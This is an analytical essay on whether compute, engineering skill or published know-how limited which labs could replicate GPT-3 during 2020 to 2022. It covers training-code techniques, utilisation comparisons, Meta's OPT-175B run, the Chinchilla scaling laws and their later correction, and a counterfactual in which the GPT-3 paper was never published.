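This finding was an algorithmic insight in the sense used here, because it showed other labs how to get more capability from their compute. Google used Meena's compute on a 2.7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the company could have benefited from the finding. Rivals could also learn the most important part without knowing any technical details. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important fact made public about the atomic bomb was that it was possible. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some 50% of his way toward that answer".

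Unlike most algorithmic insights, however, believing in scaling doesn't help a group that has no chips. DeepMind's 2022 scaling laws would have helped even a small lab by reducing the compute it needed, but confidence that a large run will work doesn't reduce the compute the run needs. EleutherAI had that confidence from the start and still could not get enough GPUs.

The GPT-3 paper also didn't persuade every company to scale up right away. Google and Meta could read it in May 2020, just as DeepMind could, but Google took about 18 months to finish PaLM and Meta took about 17 to begin its replication. The paper gave them evidence that scaling worked, but each company still had to decide whether to take chips away from other projects. Once Google did, it trained a model using eight times as much compute as GPT-3, which almost no other developer could have afforded.

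## How much did know-how matter once a group had the chips?

OpenAI published GPT-3's design, its settings and the scaling laws behind its size, but did not release the trained parameters or the code that split training across its cluster. A rival with a thousand fast chips therefore knew what to build but had to find or write the software to build it.

### The public training code

Much of that software came from Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia put the first version of its training code, Megatron-LM, online in September 2019. It relied on tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several chips. Nvidia's *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron* explains that this worked well for models of up to about 20 billion parameters on servers with eight A100s. Larger models needed several servers, and the links between servers were too slow for tensor parallelism.

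In April 2021, Narayanan and colleagues fixed this by keeping tensor parallelism inside each server and running a pipeline between servers. Nvidia added their method to the public code. Microsoft's DeepSpeed, also public, offered further ways to save memory, and many teams used the two together.

The code also contained tricks that a new team would have taken a long time to find. One reduces the time that chips sit idle in a pipeline. If each chip holds four layers, Nvidia's code can give it two separate pairs instead of four consecutive layers. Each piece of work then passes through the chips twice in shorter steps, so the last chip starts sooner. Idle time is usually (p − 1)/m of the ideal computing time, where p is the number of pipeline stages and m is the number of pieces of work each pipeline handles per batch. With v groups of layers per chip, it falls to (p − 1)/(m × v). For GPT-3,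 Nvidia split each layer over eight chips and used eight pipeline stages, so 1,024 A100s held 16 copies of the model. If a batch has 1,536 passages, each copy gets 96 and the idle time is 7/96, or about 7%. Using two groups of layers per chip halves that but doubles the data that moves between stages.

Another technique reduces the extra traffic between servers. The eight chips that share a layer all produce the same output, and a simple program would send that output to the next server eight times. Nvidia's code has each chip send only one eighth of it, through its own network card, and the receiving chips reassemble it over the fast links inside their server. Nvidia measured up to 11% more throughput from this on a model of GPT-3's size.

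Cottier argues that because OpenAI was silent about its software, Narayanan and colleagues had to spend time working out what it hadn't shared. They published 11 months after GPT-3, so waiting for their work could explain some of the delay for developers who depended on public tools, such as AI21 Labs and Meta. The wait didn't hold up DeepMind, which had already trained Gopher with its own company's tools, or the group behind PanGu-α, which used Huawei's.

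The public code made training much easier but not trivial. One of the Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 told Shevlane that a high school student could do it with Megatron and enough money. Cottier thinks the same reasoning applies to GPT-3 and the 2021 version of the code. But Sid Black of EleutherAI, who had used both tools, told Cottier they were frustrating and slow to extend, although he was glad to have them and called Megatron "really fast".

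Training on this scale still takes a lot of tuning. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) summarises several problems described in *Solar Open*, a technical report on a sparse model with 102 billion parameters. When the model's developers went from 16 to 60 servers of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, presumably per chip, until they changed how they divided the model. Fixing a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7% faster.

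### Comparing utilisation

Utilisation is the most direct measure of what engineering skill adds, because a team that doubles it can do the same work with half the chips. Published figures range from about 20% for HyperCLOVA to 46% for PaLM, with GPT-NeoX-20B at 38%. On 1,000 A100s, training GPT-3 would take 58 days at 20% utilisation and about 25 at 46%, the same speedup as having 2.3 times as many chips.

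Developers calculated these numbers differently, so the table converts them to a common basis that counts only the 6ND operations. The conversion assumes that the percentages for GPT-NeoX-20B, Yuan 1.0 and OPT-175B include recomputed work.

| Model | Chips | Usual figure | Counting only 6ND operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA, 82 billion parameters | 1,024 A100s | 20% | 20% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2,240 to 3,360 A100s | 36 to 40% | 27 to 30% |
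| GPT-NeoX-20B | 96 A100s | 38% | 28% |
| Gopher | 4,096 TPUv3s | 38% | 30% |
| Yuan 1.0 | 2,128 unnamed GPUs | 45% | 34% |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 47% | 35% |
| PaLM | Two pods of TPUv4s | 46% | 46% |

Google reported chip utilization of 57.8% for PaLM with recomputed work and 46.2% without it. EleutherAI's 38% includes recomputed work, so comparing it with PaLM's 46.2% understates Google's advantage, putting it at about 1.2 times. Measured the same way, Google got about 1.6 times as much out of its chips as EleutherAI did.

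The percentages are also calculated differently. OPT-175B's is based on the chips' speed while training was running, whereas HyperCLOVA's is based on all the work divided by the 13.4 days that Naver reported. If those 13.4 days included crashes and restarts, Naver's chips ran at more than 20% while training was running. Averaged over the two months the run took, OPT-175B's figure would fall from 35% to about 20%, no better than Naver's. So the table doesn't show that Meta's engineers were more skilled than Naver's.

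Utilisation also depends on the hardware and the model. GPT-NeoX-20B was small enough for one copy to fit on a server, and Google's pods have faster links than a GPU cluster. Most of the large runs reached between 27% and 35% utilisation, even though their developers ranged from volunteers to Nvidia's own engineers. This suggests a competent team with public code could come close to the utilisation most companies achieved, at least while its chips were working.

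### Putting a price on skill

Cottier built a simple model of how skill and compute trade off within a budget:

B = K × Q × D × c / U

Here B is the project's total compute budget and Q is the compute used in the final training run. The rental price per FLOP, c, assumes the chip runs at peak speed, so dividing it by utilisation, U, gives the price per FLOP actually performed. D is the same discount factor as for Jurassic-1, 0.63 for chips rented for a year and 0.3 for owned ones. K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, which he usually takes to be 3.

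An A100 at peak speed performs 1.12e18 FLOP in an hour, and Google charged $2.93 for that hour in 2022. GPT-3's 3.14e23 FLOP would therefore cost $820,000 on perfectly efficient chips with no discount and no trial runs. For GPT-3, the model becomes:

B = $820,000 × K × D / U

Cottier asked what values a team would need to stay within budgets of $1 million, $3 million and $10 million. The last column of the table gives the cost his suggested values imply.

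| Budget | Team that he thinks could manage it | K | D | U | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | A top lab | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $0.98 million |
| $3 million | A startup with four engineers who each have a year's experience | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | $2.9 million |
| $10 million | Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

"Experience" here means full-time work on training models with at least a billion parameters. In his conclusions, Cottier doubles his cost estimate for a top lab to $2 million, with a 90% interval from $0.5 million to $5 million. He is more than 80% confident that Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI could have replicated GPT-3 at that cost by May 2022. For the four less experienced people, he estimates $10 million, with an interval from $3 million to $30 million. The intervals overlap, and he is 70% confident that the picture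 is roughly right.

The model exaggerates the value of skill because it counts cheaper chips as part of skill. In these examples, the $10 million team pays 8.8 times as much as the top lab. A factor of 2.5 comes from needing more trial runs, 1.7 from lower utilisation, and 2.1 from renting chips instead of owning them. Cottier defends including the chip discount by correctly noting that the most talented teams tend to work at companies with their own data centres, but this means the discount measures access to compute. If the $10 million team got the same discount, it would pay about 4.2 times as much as the top lab.

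EleutherAI also did better than the model would suggest for a small team. Its K was about 1.5, lower than Cottier assumes for a top lab, though he treats this as an exception. Evidence from companies doesn't settle what a normal K would be. A researcher at an industry lab told him that a team learning from scratch might need ten times as much compute for its investigations as for the final run. Even an experienced team, the researcher said, would almost certainly need as much for its investigations as for the final run. Cottier also acknowledges that utilisation doesn't seem to rise steadily with experience.

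Skilled people cost money too. Cottier estimates that replicating GPT-3 took a core team of about 10 people (range 4 to 20), about 40% of whom had to work on training infrastructure. Ten engineers on $150,000 a year would cost $750,000 for six months. Contracts of one or two years would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, about as much as the final training run. A company could afford this, but it still had to find people with the right experience, and few had trained models of this size.

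### Meta's OPT-175B run

The best record of what this work involved comes from Meta, which set out to replicate GPT-3 in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters whose settings largely follow GPT-3's. Meta also released the training code and a 114-page logbook in which its engineers recorded the problems they dealt with each day.

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. It has its own data centres but seems to have rented these chips from Microsoft Azure. *OPT 175B*, a web page that reconstructs the run from Meta's records, cites terms in the logbook that only Azure uses.

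Meta split each layer with Megatron's tensor parallelism, without a pipeline, and used its own software to spread the parameters and the other numbers that training stores over all the chips. This is close to ZeRO-3 combined with tensor parallelism, which Narayanan and colleagues had suggested might scale better than ZeRO-3 alone. Meta's run supports that suggestion, since each chip reached up to 147 teraFLOP per second.

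Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) describes this speed as about 17% higher than Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware. That is correct if the baseline is the 126 teraFLOP per second that Nvidia and Microsoft measured for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model three times as large. But Nvidia had already reported 148 teraFLOP per second for a model with 145 billion parameters. Meta therefore roughly matched the speed of the public code with a different method, which is still impressive.

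The run needed about 33 days of computing but took 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 inclusive, although Susan Zhang, who led the work, gave its length as 56 days. *OPT 175B* calculates that the chips were doing useful training for only 52% to 59% of the run, depending on which length is used. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the calculation assumes that the chips always ran at their best speed.

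Hardware failures caused many of the stops. Zhang and colleagues had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. For a manual restart, they paused training, ran tests to find the faulty servers, removed them from the cluster and continued from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 servers in two months. The run used 124 servers at a time, assuming each held eight chips.

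This was a high failure rate even for large training runs. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) lists failure figures for several such runs, and the table shows them converted to a common rate.

| Run | Chips | Reported failures | Per 1,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, worst reported period | 992 A100s | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks | About 2.9 |
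| BLOOM | 384 GPUs | 1 to 2 GPU failures a week | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Llama 3, a later Meta model | 16,384 H100s | 466 interruptions in 54 days | About 0.5 |

The comparison is rough because the BLOOM figure includes only broken GPUs, while the other two include every interruption. But Meta's chips seem to have been unusually unreliable, and an equally skilled team with better hardware would have lost less time.

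Zhang and colleagues at Meta also had to deal with unstable training, in which the model's prediction error sometimes rose suddenly instead of falling. They found that they could recover by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, but choosing the copy took judgement. The software multiplies very small numbers by a scaling factor so that they don't round to zero in a two-byte format, and this factor tended to collapse to zero when training went wrong. The team looked for a copy from when the factor was still at least 1, and after which the outputs of the last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit.

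Meta's researchers tried several fixes while OPT-175B was training. Limiting large updates to the model more strictly helped early on. They also tried a simpler training method, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back. A newer version of Megatron made training faster and more stable. Before training, they had left out parts of the Pile because tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters suggested that these could cause instability. The GPT-3 paper included none of this, and Meta's researchers note that developers generally don't publish such details.

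Cottier counts 11 people on the core team and estimates that the final run cost $1.7 million, with a 90% interval from $1.5 million to $2.3 million. The cost estimate is probably too low if Meta paid for its chips while they were idle. Keeping 992 A100s for 56 to 63 days amounts to 1.3 to 1.5 million chip-hours. At Google's price with a one-year commitment, that would cost $2.5 million to $2.8 million, although a customer as large as Meta may have paid less.

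Zhang and colleagues estimate that experiments, smaller models and downtime roughly doubled the total, which suggests a K of about 2. Some of the increase came from eight smaller models that Meta wanted to release anyway. Meta AI also says experiments can use ten times as many resources as the final run, but it doesn't say that this happened with OPT-175B.

It is less clear how well the finished model matched GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 16 standard tests. OPT-175B did about as well on 10 and worse on three, and the results on the other three were too erratic to interpret. Its average score was close to GPT-3's when the input contained no examples and somewhat lower when it did. Cottier at first called the project a successful replication. After readers told him that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse, he wrote that he would probably no longer call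 it that. Those users may have been comparing it with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had improved since 2020. OPT-175B clearly meets the standard for matching GPT-3 if training compute is the only criterion.

### Why did replication get cheaper?

Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a sevenfold drop in less than two years. He attributes most of the drop to better chips. An A100 had two and a half times the V100's peak speed, and by 2022 the two rented for a similar price.

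He adds that an A100 can be up to six times as efficient as a V100, partly because it has more than twice the memory, so a model needs fewer chips. That estimate is probably too high. A developer who needs twice as many chips to hold a model also has twice as many working on it, so the run takes about half as long. Extra memory saves money only if it lets the chips spend less time communicating or recomputing results.

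GPT-3 needed about 2.5 million V100-hours by Narayanan and colleagues' estimate, and OPT-175B needed about 0.8 million A100-hours, not counting downtime.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Faster chips | 2.5 |
| Higher utilisation (about 35% against 28%) | 1.3 |
| Lower assumed price per chip-hour ($2.2 against $4.8) | 2.2 |
| Total | About 7 |

The price difference is the least certain part, because OpenAI never disclosed what it paid. If both developers had paid the same hourly price, the cost would have fallen by a factor of about three. Better software accounts for little of that drop. It mainly saved companies such as Meta from spending months writing their own.

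### What DeepMind discovered in 2022

Rivals in 2021 also didn't know that they would have needed less compute if they had trained smaller models on more text. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022) showed that most large models had far too many parameters for the amount of text their developers trained them on. The paper introduced Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and performed significantly better.

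OpenAI's earlier advice had favored large models with short training runs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI went wrong by extrapolating from the early part of training runs, which made such models look better than they were. GPT-3 and Gopher both trained on one to two tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20.

DeepMind reached its result by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It then fitted a formula for the prediction error, or loss, of a finished model:

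L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for an ideal model, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is from training on too little text. The constants in the published paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

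Putting in GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

The shortage of text adds four times as much error as the shortage of parameters. A smaller model trained on more text could therefore do as well with less compute.

With a fixed budget, adding 1% to the parameters means using about 1% less text. This lowers the formula's second term by α% and raises the third by β%. The balance between parameters and text is best when these changes cancel out, which means α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

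Cottier looked for the smallest budget at which a well-balanced model would have GPT-3's predicted error. He found a model with about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17 = 2.00

C = 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion = 1.05e23 FLOP

This is a third of GPT-3's 3.15e23 FLOP, so the insight appears to reduce the compute needed by a factor of three. By comparison, raising utilisation from HyperCLOVA's level to PaLM's yields 2.3 times as much compute from the same chips.

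### A correction to the formula

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data for 240 of DeepMind's models by reading the position and colour of each point in one of its graphs, then fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind had rounded the constants in its paper, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone raises the third term by about 13% for a typical amount of text. The program that fitted the formula had also stopped before it found the best values, as DeepMind's researchers confirmed.

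The published constants had also conflicted with DeepMind's other results. For Chinchilla's compute budget, they imply a ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, and its two other methods supported that ratio. The corrected constants also give about 20. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had found a similar conflict. For Gopher's compute budget, the published formula gives an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters, while another of DeepMind's methods, applied to a different dataset, gives 73 billion. A new fit to data from that second dataset gave 70 billion.

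Besiroglu and colleagues' constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, Cottier's calculation gives a considerably smaller saving. The table also shows the effect of removing only the rounding.

| Constants | GPT-3's predicted error | Parameters needed | Tokens needed | Compute | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as published | 2.00 | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05e23 FLOP | 3.0 |
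| DeepMind's, without rounding | 1.98 | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 1.3e23 FLOP | 2.4 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' | 2.01 | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.9e23 FLOP | 1.6 |

Knowing how to balance model size and training data would have saved more compute for developers whose models were further from the right balance. Under the corrected constants, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's predicted error with half the compute, and Megatron-Turing NLG's with a third of the compute.

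These multipliers are still rough. The standard error of B in the new fit is more than half of B's value, and GPT-3 has 11 times as many parameters as the largest models used to fit the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested DeepMind's formula on models trained with more compute than those it was fitted to, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap grew. The formula also describes models trained on DeepMind's data, so it predicts the error of a GPT-3-sized model trained on that data, not the error of GPT-3 itself. The basic advice is more reliable than any one prediction. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, α and β are nearly equal in practice, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is almost the same at every compute budget.

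### Could a smaller group have used the insight?

The correction matters most for groups that were short of chips. By the corrected constants, EleutherAI's 96 A100s would have needed nearly nine months to train a model with GPT-3's predicted error, instead of less than five. The model would have had 41 billion parameters instead of 15 billion, which would also have made the engineering harder, because Nvidia's first method worked well only up to about 20 billion. EleutherAI would have had to collect less data, 0.78 trillion tokens instead of 1.17 trillion, but that is still more than four times the 180 billion tokens in Meta's dataset for OPT-175B.

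Cottier estimated that a final training run following DeepMind's advice would cost $290,000 on a developer's own chips or $960,000 on rented ones. The corrected compute raises these to about $530,000 and $1.75 million. He expected the lower cost to put a GPT-3-like model within reach of about 100 more developers by August 2024 if skill were no obstacle, but cut that to 20 to allow for the shortage of skilled people. Both developer counts are guesses based on his uncorrected compute estimate, so they are probably too high.

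A small group could hardly have made this discovery, since DeepMind had to train hundreds of models to make it, some nearly as large as GPT-NeoX-20B. But other groups could use the result as soon as DeepMind published it. BigScience was already training BLOOM and, according to *BLOOM* (2022), added 25 billion tokens to the run in response. It was too late to choose a smaller model, so BigScience got only a small part of the benefit.

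## Does the 2021 record show that compute was the larger barrier?

The argument that compute was the larger barrier makes three claims about the two years after GPT-3 and draws a conclusion from them:

1. OpenAI had published most of its method, so rivals knew what to build.
2. Every group that matched GPT-3 had thousands of chips.
3. Groups that knew the method but lacked the chips fell short.
4. Access to compute therefore decided who matched GPT-3.

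The table lists the relevant models in rough order of completion. "Disputed" means that sources conflict on a figure or that the figure depends on an unconfirmed token count.

| Model | Developer | Chips | Who owned or paid for them | Estimated FLOP | Finished | Passed 1e23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | V100s, number undisclosed | Microsoft | 3.1e23 | About October 2019 | Yes |
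| Gopher | DeepMind | 4,096 TPUv3s | Google | 5.0e23 | December 2020 | Yes |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 2,048 Ascend 910s, later 1,024 | Probably Peng Cheng Laboratory | 5.3e22 (disputed) | About April 2021 | Probably not |
| HyperCLOVA, 204 billion parameters | Naver | Undisclosed | Probably Naver | 5.4e22 to 6.9e23 (disputed) | About May 2021 or later | Probably |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 800 GPUs, type undisclosed | Probably rented by AI21 | 3.2e23 | About June 2021 | Yes |
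| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | 2,240 to 3,360 A100s (disputed) | Nvidia | 8.6e23 | About July 2021 | Yes |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 2,128 GPUs, type undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2.65e23 | About July 2021 | Yes |
| HyperCLOVA, 82 billion parameters | Naver | 1,024 A100s | Naver | 1.5e23 | By September 2021 | Yes |
| LaMDA (base model) | Google | 1,024 TPUv3s | Google | 2.7e23 to 3.55e23 | By September 2021 | Yes |
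| PaLM | Google | Two pods of TPUv4s | Google | 2.5e24 | About November 2021 | Yes |
| 52-billion-parameter model | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 1.2e23 | By December 2021 | Yes |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | Up to 1,920 Ascend 910s, plus V100s | Peng Cheng Laboratory and Baidu | 4.7e23 (disputed) | Still training in December 2021 | Unconfirmed |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 992 A100s | Probably rented by Meta | 3.1e23 | January 2022 | Yes |
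| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 96 A100s | CoreWeave | 5.7e22 to 9.3e22 (disputed) | January 2022 | No |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | TPUs, number undisclosed | Google | 5.9e23 | By March 2022 | Yes |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 384 A100s | French state | 3.9e23 | July 2022 | Yes |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 768 A100s | Zhipu.AI | 3.1e23 | By August 2022 | Yes |

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the chip counts for Jurassic-1 and GLM-130B, and the token counts behind the compute figures for BLOOM, GLM-130B and Anthropic's model. Several of GPT-3's developers left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021.

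*A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 4,480 A100s for Megatron-Turing NLG, which is every GPU in the Selene supercomputer, but the developers' speed tests used at most 3,360. It also lists 300 billion training tokens for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which would put its training compute at 4.7e23 FLOP, but Baidu's paper gives no token count.

### Was the method public?

Labs trying to match GPT-3 could read most of the method. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which summarizes Cottier's study, reports that the developers in all nine of its case studies published their model's design, settings and details of the training process. Cottier estimates that a full list of settings saves a rival 8% of the total compute cost of replicating a model, with a 90% interval from 1% to 20%. He also thinks copying GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI about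 a month.

Code and data were also hard to get, but the resulting delays were probably short. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. He estimates that EleutherAI lost another four weeks because it lacked a large enough dataset and the code to prepare one. These guesses are rough (the interval for the two-month delay runs from one to six months), but even their upper ends are short compared with the 20 months between GPT-3's publication and Meta's completion of OPT-175B.

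### How many chips did a group need?

Four groups each trained a model on the scale of GPT-3 with fewer than 1,000 chips, so the claim that it took thousands is wrong. BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 A100s in 105 days, and the Tsinghua group trained GLM-130B on 768 in 60 days. AI21 Labs used 800 GPUs for Jurassic-1, and Meta used 992 for its model. At 30% utilisation, Jurassic-1 would have taken about 50 days to train if AI21's GPUs were A100s, or about four months if they were V100s.

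Total chip time mattered more than the number of chips. Training BLOOM took about 970,000 A100-hours and GLM-130B about 1.1 million, while GPT-NeoX-20B took only 180,000. A group with a few hundred connected A100s could therefore match GPT-3 if it kept them for more than three months.

A corrected claim, that every group that matched GPT-3 used a great deal of compute, would be true by definition, because "matching" here means training with at least 1e23 FLOP. It would be informative only if nobody could have made an equally good model with much less compute.

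DeepMind's scaling laws suggest that, at least with the methods of the time, even a model with the best balance of parameters and text would have needed 1.05e23 to 1.9e23 FLOP to reach GPT-3's predicted error, depending on which constants are right. GPT-NeoX-20B used less than that and performed significantly worse than GPT-3. PanGu-α adds little evidence, because Cottier's main reason for being 90% confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3 is that it used less compute.

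### Did informed groups fall short because they lacked chips?

EleutherAI is the only clear example of a group that knew the method, tried to replicate GPT-3 and lacked enough hardware. PanGu-α's developers had a large cluster, and most university groups never tried.

Even EleutherAI had another reason to build a smaller model. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) examined why so few language models had between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters. EleutherAI told them that it had stopped at 20 billion because its members wanted other people to be able to use the model, and a single GPU can run a finished model of that size but not one with 40 billion.

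A small model can still use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. GPT-NeoX-20B trained on 472 billion tokens in 78 days on EleutherAI's 96 chips. It would have reached the threshold of 1e23 FLOP after about 830 billion tokens, which would have taken the same chips about four and a half months. Black's view that his team lacked GPUs holds for GPT-3's full compute, which would have taken about 14 months.

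The evidence that informed groups fell short because they lacked chips therefore comes mainly from one project. Even if many such groups had failed for that reason, it would show only that compute was necessary, not that it was sufficient. Google, for example, had the chips and still took 18 months to surpass GPT-3.

### How did Cottier rank the obstacles?

Cottier concluded that access to compute was the largest obstacle and that machine-learning and engineering expertise came second. He ranked the ability to independently discover algorithmic insights lower, because most of the insights a rival needed became public.

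His main evidence for putting compute first is its cost. Every developer that succeeded needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for compute. In his model of an average project, the total compute cost was 16 times the labour cost of $1.7 million (90% interval 3 to 81 times). He estimates that the raw text for GPT-3's dataset cost $660,000 to produce, and puts the cost of compute at 31 times that amount.

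The comparison with labour probably overstates the difference. Cottier also estimates that compute made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries, or only about seven times the cost of salaries. The same model can produce both results because extreme values strongly affect the average of very uncertain ratios.

Cost is also a poor measure of difficulty. Cottier acknowledges that a shortage of talent can hold a project back even when salaries are a small part of its budget, since few people have the skills and training more takes time. The rental price of chips also doesn't show how hard it is to find several hundred on one fast network.

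Cottier also cites EleutherAI's shortage of GPUs and PanGu-α's short training run. He gives roughly equal weight to three explanations for the short run: the developers ran out of time, ran out of money, or hit a technical problem they couldn't solve before a deadline. A technical problem would be evidence that expertise was the obstacle, so PanGu-α only partly supports his ranking.

He ranks expertise second because several of the researchers he consulted stressed it and because only labs with teams of at least 10 people had succeeded, with BLOOM as a possible exception.

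The barriers ranked differently for the richest companies. Rethink Priorities reports Cottier's view that DeepMind and Google lacked only the insight that scaling up would be worthwhile. So his overall ranking fits groups such as EleutherAI better than it fits Google.

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research and consulted about 30 experts, around 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He says that many of his main conclusions depend on arguments and intuitions, without much hard evidence. His ranking is an informed judgement, and he did not measure how much each obstacle delayed a typical group.

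### What else could explain who succeeded?

Labs that had enough chips usually also had money and skilled staff, so success may have depended on any of the three. Engineering also became harder at the point where hardware became more expensive. Villalobos and colleagues note that engineers have to rewrite much of the code once a model exceeds about 20 billion parameters and outgrows a single server. A group that moved from 20 billion to 175 billion parameters therefore needed both more chips and more expertise.

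The sponsored projects partly separate these factors, since the Tsinghua group and BigScience matched GPT-3 once others supplied the chips. Villalobos and colleagues also corresponded with people who trained such models, and none named the 20-billion threshold as a major factor in their decisions. But BigScience also had engineers from Hugging Face, and both projects came late enough to use Nvidia's improved public code. These cases make compute a more likely explanation but don't rule out the others.

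The table probably also misses failed projects, because companies have little reason to announce them. If many groups had enough chips but could not make the software work, the table understates the importance of know-how. It also leaves out groups that never started because of the price, which biases it the other way, and nobody knows which kind of group was more common. Surveys can omit successful models too. Villalobos and colleagues left Anthropic's model out of their dataset of 238 notable systems because it didn't meet their inclusion criteria.

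Some companies that owned plenty of chips matched GPT-3 late or trained only smaller models. Villalobos and colleagues found that top laboratories had produced a significant number of the models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Luan said that researchers at Google often couldn't get the chips, and the same may have been true at other companies. But a company that owns enough chips still has access to compute when it chooses to use them for something else. If that choice counted as a lack of access, no case could count against the compute argument.

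Training data was another obstacle, especially outside English. Cottier's estimate of $660,000 is for GPT-3's mostly English text, much of which came from a free public archive of web pages. A Korean company without Naver's own stock of text could not simply buy an equivalent, so the data may have been as hard to get as the chips. But no developer in the table is known to have abandoned a model for lack of text, and the Chinese groups assembled large datasets within a year or so of GPT-3's publication. The need for data probably limited the number of competitors more in Korea than elsewhere.

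### Why the table cannot show how much know-how mattered

Even a complete and accurate table would leave a more basic problem. OpenAI had published its method, so all the groups that tried to match GPT-3 started with much the same knowledge. That shared knowledge cannot explain why some succeeded and others did not, but this doesn't mean that they would have done as well without it.

The problem is easy to see in numbers. Suppose that a group without OpenAI's knowledge would have needed k times as much compute to get an equally good model. With C as the compute a group can use, it succeeds if:

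C ≥ k × 1e23 FLOP

For groups that had read the paper, k was 1, so only C could separate those that succeeded from those that failed. Twelve of the rivals' models in the table clearly passed this test. If the paper had never appeared and k had been 3, the developers would have needed 3e23 FLOP. Eight of the twelve models used at least that much, three used less, and it is uncertain whether LaMDA used enough. If k had been 10, only PaLM would have passed.

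These values of k are invented, and some groups would have responded by using more compute. The table would look the same whether the true value was 3 or 10, because every group in it had access to the published method.

Cottier estimates that published settings save 8% of the compute cost. That estimate doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the settings and assumes that a group already knows a model of this size is worth training and roughly how to build it. A group without that knowledge might never have started.

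His ranking has the same problem. He placed independent discovery low because rivals didn't need to discover much. That fairly describes what held them back after May 2020, but it doesn't show how hard the discoveries would have been to make, or how long a rival would have taken without OpenAI's papers.

### A 2021 without the GPT-3 paper

Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in secret, without publishing the GPT-3 paper or the scaling laws behind it, and without selling access to the model. Other labs would still have had most of the same hardware, since Google's TPU pods and Huawei's Ascend 910 were older than the paper.

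Without GPT-3, labs would probably have built far fewer large models. EleutherAI and Meta would have had nothing to replicate, and PanGu-α's developers would have had one less reason to start. Nvidia and Microsoft might still have built a large model, since Microsoft held the record for model size before GPT-3. DeepMind was already scaling up and would probably have built a comparable model eventually.

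In that imagined 2021, chips would have been as scarce and training as difficult as in the real one, and the only difference would have been how many people knew what OpenAI knew. Yet at the end of the year, an observer might have found one or two models of GPT-3's size and several companies that owned enough chips to build one but had not. The observer would naturally have concluded that know-how was the larger barrier.

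How long this would have lasted depends on how quickly someone else made the same discoveries. Cottier's best guess is six months, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18 months. Counting from May 2020, six months would have put the discoveries in about November 2020, and the 2021 models might have arrived only somewhat later than they did. Eighteen months would have put them in November 2021, and almost none of that year's models would have existed. If the rival had kept its discoveries secret, other groups would have remained unaware of them for longer.

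Cottier estimates, with little confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in about October 2019, seven months before it published the paper. Google had enough chips throughout those months, but no comparable model from Google or anyone else is known from that period. This fits the idea that know-how matters more when only one developer has it. The evidence is weak, however, because seven months is short for a project of this size, and Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws partway through.

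### Later models and private know-how

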